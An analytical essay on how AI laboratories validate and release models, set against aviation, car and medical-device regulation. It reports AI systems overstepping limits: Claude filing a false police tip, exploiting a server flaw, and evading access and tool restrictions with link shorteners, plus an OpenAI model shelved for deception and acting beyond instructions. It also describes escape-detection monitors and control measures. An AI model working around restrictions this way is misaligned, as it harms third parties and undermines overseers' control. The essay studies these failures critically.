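Good test scores and uneventful releases create false assurance. Each model that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. The history of GPT-2 fits this account, since OpenAI became less cautious after nothing bad had happened. But it fits equally well with the view that this change was reasonable, because GPT-2 was fairly harmless and a company that still refused to release anything like it would have learned nothing from experience.

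Barkett and colleagues base their case for structural secrecy largely on the public departures of safety researchers, such as Jan Leike, who resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment in 2024. Insiders are valuable witnesses because they saw decisions that outsiders did not. But people who resign in protest are a self-selected group, and colleagues who thought the company was handling risk sensibly had no reason to announce that they were staying.

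The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. The paper notes that the laboratories write, carry out and enforce the policies meant to restrain them, and that most of the people with the expertise to judge a model work at the companies that build them. "Erosion" is a slightly odd word for this, because no regulator has ever had powers over AI models comparable to the strong powers the FAA once had over Boeing, many of which it gave away.

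The argument's main weakness is that it relies on organisations that had disasters, which cannot show how often similar organisations avoid them. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot offer a smoking gun". They also concede that AI laboratories employ large safety teams and talk about catastrophe far more than NASA or Boeing did, though they doubt that this awareness helps much while the incentives stay the same.

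OpenAI's record offers some evidence that safety policies loosen in response to competitors and some that they tighten in response to new information about risk. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, subject to conditions such as announcing the change. This looks like drift, or at least preparation for it. In August 2026 OpenAI began rewriting the policy because, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, one of its models had come close to the policy's critical threshold for hacking ability. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, which a company concerned only with speed would not accept. Two revisions at one company are very limited evidence, but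 they suggest that the direction can change.

### Claude on other people's websites

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and perform them. One page was on a police site that asks the public for information about killings, and Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might know something.

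Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days later, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms. The department had not known about the tip until then. Officers found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

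The harm was slight because somebody else's website labelled the tip as spam and it never reached detectives. Anthropic's own precautions played no part. Inventing small tasks for a web page would have been routine office work if the model had practised on copies. The stakes were higher because the pages were live and the model could submit forms. Alexey Grigorev's coding agent erased his database for much the same reason. His website job was small, but its stakes depended on what the agent could reach.

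Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of event and three other kinds. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. The company briefed the White House and notified each agency. It says the cases it has identified so far had "minimal real-world impact", and it considers them much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

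Most of the cases are forms of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This is awkward for the company because customers also pay for persistence. An agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use to a programmer who leaves it running overnight. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make working around restrictions less likely.

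Other laboratories and testers had similar trouble. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* refers to a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation affected an outside company's systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately allowed internet access in its own security tests, a practice it has since ended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Claude took actions beyond the scope of the institute's test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. Outside testers therefore don't automatically have better habits, particularly if they come from the same field and learned to run tests the same way.

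#### How the practice became dangerous

Laboratories may have begun testing models on the live internet out of habit, because software engineers routinely try things on the real web. That would be carry-over in the sense used for hospitals and cars. A simpler explanation is that the practice was once safe. A model that can only read web pages does no harm to a police site. The same test became risky when models learned to fill in forms and look for ways round barriers, and the testers did not reassess the risk. Boeing made a similar mistake when it gave MCAS more power but kept its assumptions about pilots.

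Nobody outside the companies can tell how much each explanation contributed. The second is harder to guard against because it can happen without anyone being careless. A team can follow last year's procedure exactly while the model it is testing changes.

Slow detection is a separate weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of security tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, in a set of records it had overlooked. Iterative deployment assumes that developers learn from what goes wrong, but the company could not learn from this incident during the seven months it went undetected.

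Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found nothing else of similar severity. It did find the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but a search designed after those incidents might well be better at finding them than at finding something new.

#### What the laboratories changed

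After these discoveries Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had already built a monitor that watches for a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the monitor blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now trains its models in an environment without internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

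Taking tests offline makes them less realistic, and validation needs evidence from realistic use. Customers will use these agents on the live web, where a model that behaved well on a copied website may behave differently. Its developer would then learn this from customers. Waymo dealt with the same problem by moving from closed courses to public roads in phases. A laboratory could do the same, starting with replicas, then letting the model read live pages without submitting anything, and only later letting it act while a person approves each action. That last stage would need some evidence that the person is paying attention, given how users of Claude Code treated their permission prompts.

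The October report also supports a more generous reading. Anthropic published embarrassing events that had done almost no damage and that outsiders would probably never have connected to the company; the police had not. Aviation became safer partly because crews report minor lapses, and Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous, no-fault reporting system for AI. A company that reported only its serious accidents would look better but be less safe. However, Anthropic chose what to include, and the report can't show how many similar events nobody found.

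### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The new model was supposed to be much better at working without help, but on 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

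Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked of it without checking back for instructions. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence, which had led Claude to get around other people's restrictions, was therefore one reason OpenAI held back a product.

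OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is the clearest evidence of strong discipline at any laboratory. OpenAI had a finished model, a release date and impatient competitors, but it acted on a bad test result before any customer was harmed. NASA launched Challenger despite having more warning. In the formula for when validation is worthwhile, OpenAI bore the whole cost of withholding the model, while outsiders would have borne much of the harm from releasing it. A firm that considered only its own money might well have released the model.

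It is unclear how much the decision shows. OpenAI has not said what its threshold was or whether it set the threshold before seeing the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it followed a binding rule or made a judgement at the time. The timing was also convenient. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, when the industry was under pressure over safety. According to Siddiqui, demand for the existing Astra model had strained OpenAI's computers so badly that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company short of computing power loses less by postponing a launch. Finally, an agent that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, so OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to delay it even without concerns about catastrophic risk.

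The decision can be sincere despite these doubts, since good safety decisions often have commercial reasons too, as Waymo's do. But the doubts make it a weaker guide to what the laboratory will do in the harder case, when a model that customers would love fails a test for reasons they would never notice.

The delay was short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). The company may have fixed the problem quickly or been under pressure to declare it fixed, and the published record does not show which. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which is plausible but hard to check without knowing the schedule it would otherwise have kept.

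Laboratories have paused training as well as shelved a model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning while it strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic also paused some training and reassigned teams to security work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. But Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither company is stopping, and that the industry has settled on the milder word "pacing".

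Release is no longer the only decision that matters. AI companies use new models to write code and do research before releasing them, so an unreleased model may already have access to important systems. The incidents of 2026 happened during tests and internal work, before the public was involved. For the Astra models, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before more employees can use it. According to Ray, Jain said the company wants its models to be safe in-house as well as after release.

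### Who sets the standard and who can say no

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra belonged to OpenAI at every stage. That is the largest difference between AI models and the other high-stakes products:

| Product | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the United States | Congress and the FDA | The maker, with FDA review of the evidence | The FDA, before sale |
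| Cars in the United States | NHTSA, though not for how well software drives | The maker, with spot checks by NHTSA | The maker before sale, NHTSA and some states afterwards |
| Airliners | Aviation authorities | The maker, whose employees also approve much of the work for the regulator | The authority, before and after entry into service |
| Leading AI models in the United States | Mostly the laboratory | The laboratory and any outsiders it admits | Mostly the laboratory's leaders |

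Barkett and colleagues compare the laboratories' position to the delegated certification of the 737 MAX, but the laboratories face somewhat less outside control than Boeing did. Boeing's employees checked the aircraft against rules that the government had written, and the FAA could have refused the certificate. Even a carmaker that certifies its own brakes has to meet a federal standard for them. An AI laboratory writes the standard, judges its own models against it and decides what to do if one fails.

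Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders "can approve or reject" the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The policy forbids releasing a model with high capabilities in a dangerous area until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. If the capabilities reach a critical level, safeguards must also be in place during development. But the company decides what counts as sufficient. In the title of a 2025 analysis cited by Barkett and colleagues, Coggins and colleagues write that the policy "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices".

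The law has started to fill the gap, mostly by requiring disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but they don't need permission to release a model. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission demand that a provider restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. This is closer to NHTSA's power to order a recall than to the FDA's power to refuse approval.

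Governments can also informally ask a laboratory to change how it releases a model. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with separate approval for each customer. An informal request can work faster than certification, but it has no published criteria, so neither the company nor the public knows what evidence would satisfy the government next time.

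A full approval regime would be difficult to build. Aviation authorities took decades to write their standards, even though aircraft change slowly. Nobody yet has a test for deception comparable to measuring the stopping distance of brakes. A regulator that insisted on one might write a bad test into law, or hold back models that are useful for medicine and for repairing security flaws. These are good reasons to be careful about what an approval process would measure, but they don't explain why only the developer should judge the result.

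Barkett and colleagues suggest starting with independence, through outside evaluators who don't depend on a developer's cooperation or money, and safety teams whose authority to halt a release is separate from the authority to ship it. They also distinguish between two kinds of staged release. In the first, a model advances to the next stage unless somebody proves it dangerous, which reverses the burden of proof as NASA did; in the second, it advances only when there is positive evidence that it is safe. OpenAI's internal test for Astra is of the second, better kind, although the people who can halt a model and the people who want to ship it still answer to the same leaders.

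OpenAI says it would accept more outside control. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, writes that the laboratories "largely set their own rules" and asks Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also announced support for four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that would assess AI risks, and admitted that OpenAI had not previously backed some of them.

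Companies often call for regulation when they expect to help write it, and rules that bind every leading laboratory would keep OpenAI from losing ground by being cautious alone. That motive is no reason to dismiss the proposal. It is close to what Acemoglu and Lensman's model predicts, because a firm that bears only part of the harm from going too fast will go too fast, and so will its rivals. OpenAI could shelve one model for a few weeks without falling far behind. But if a laboratory needed a year to make a model safe, its competitors would sell theirs in the meantime unless somebody had the power to make them wait too.
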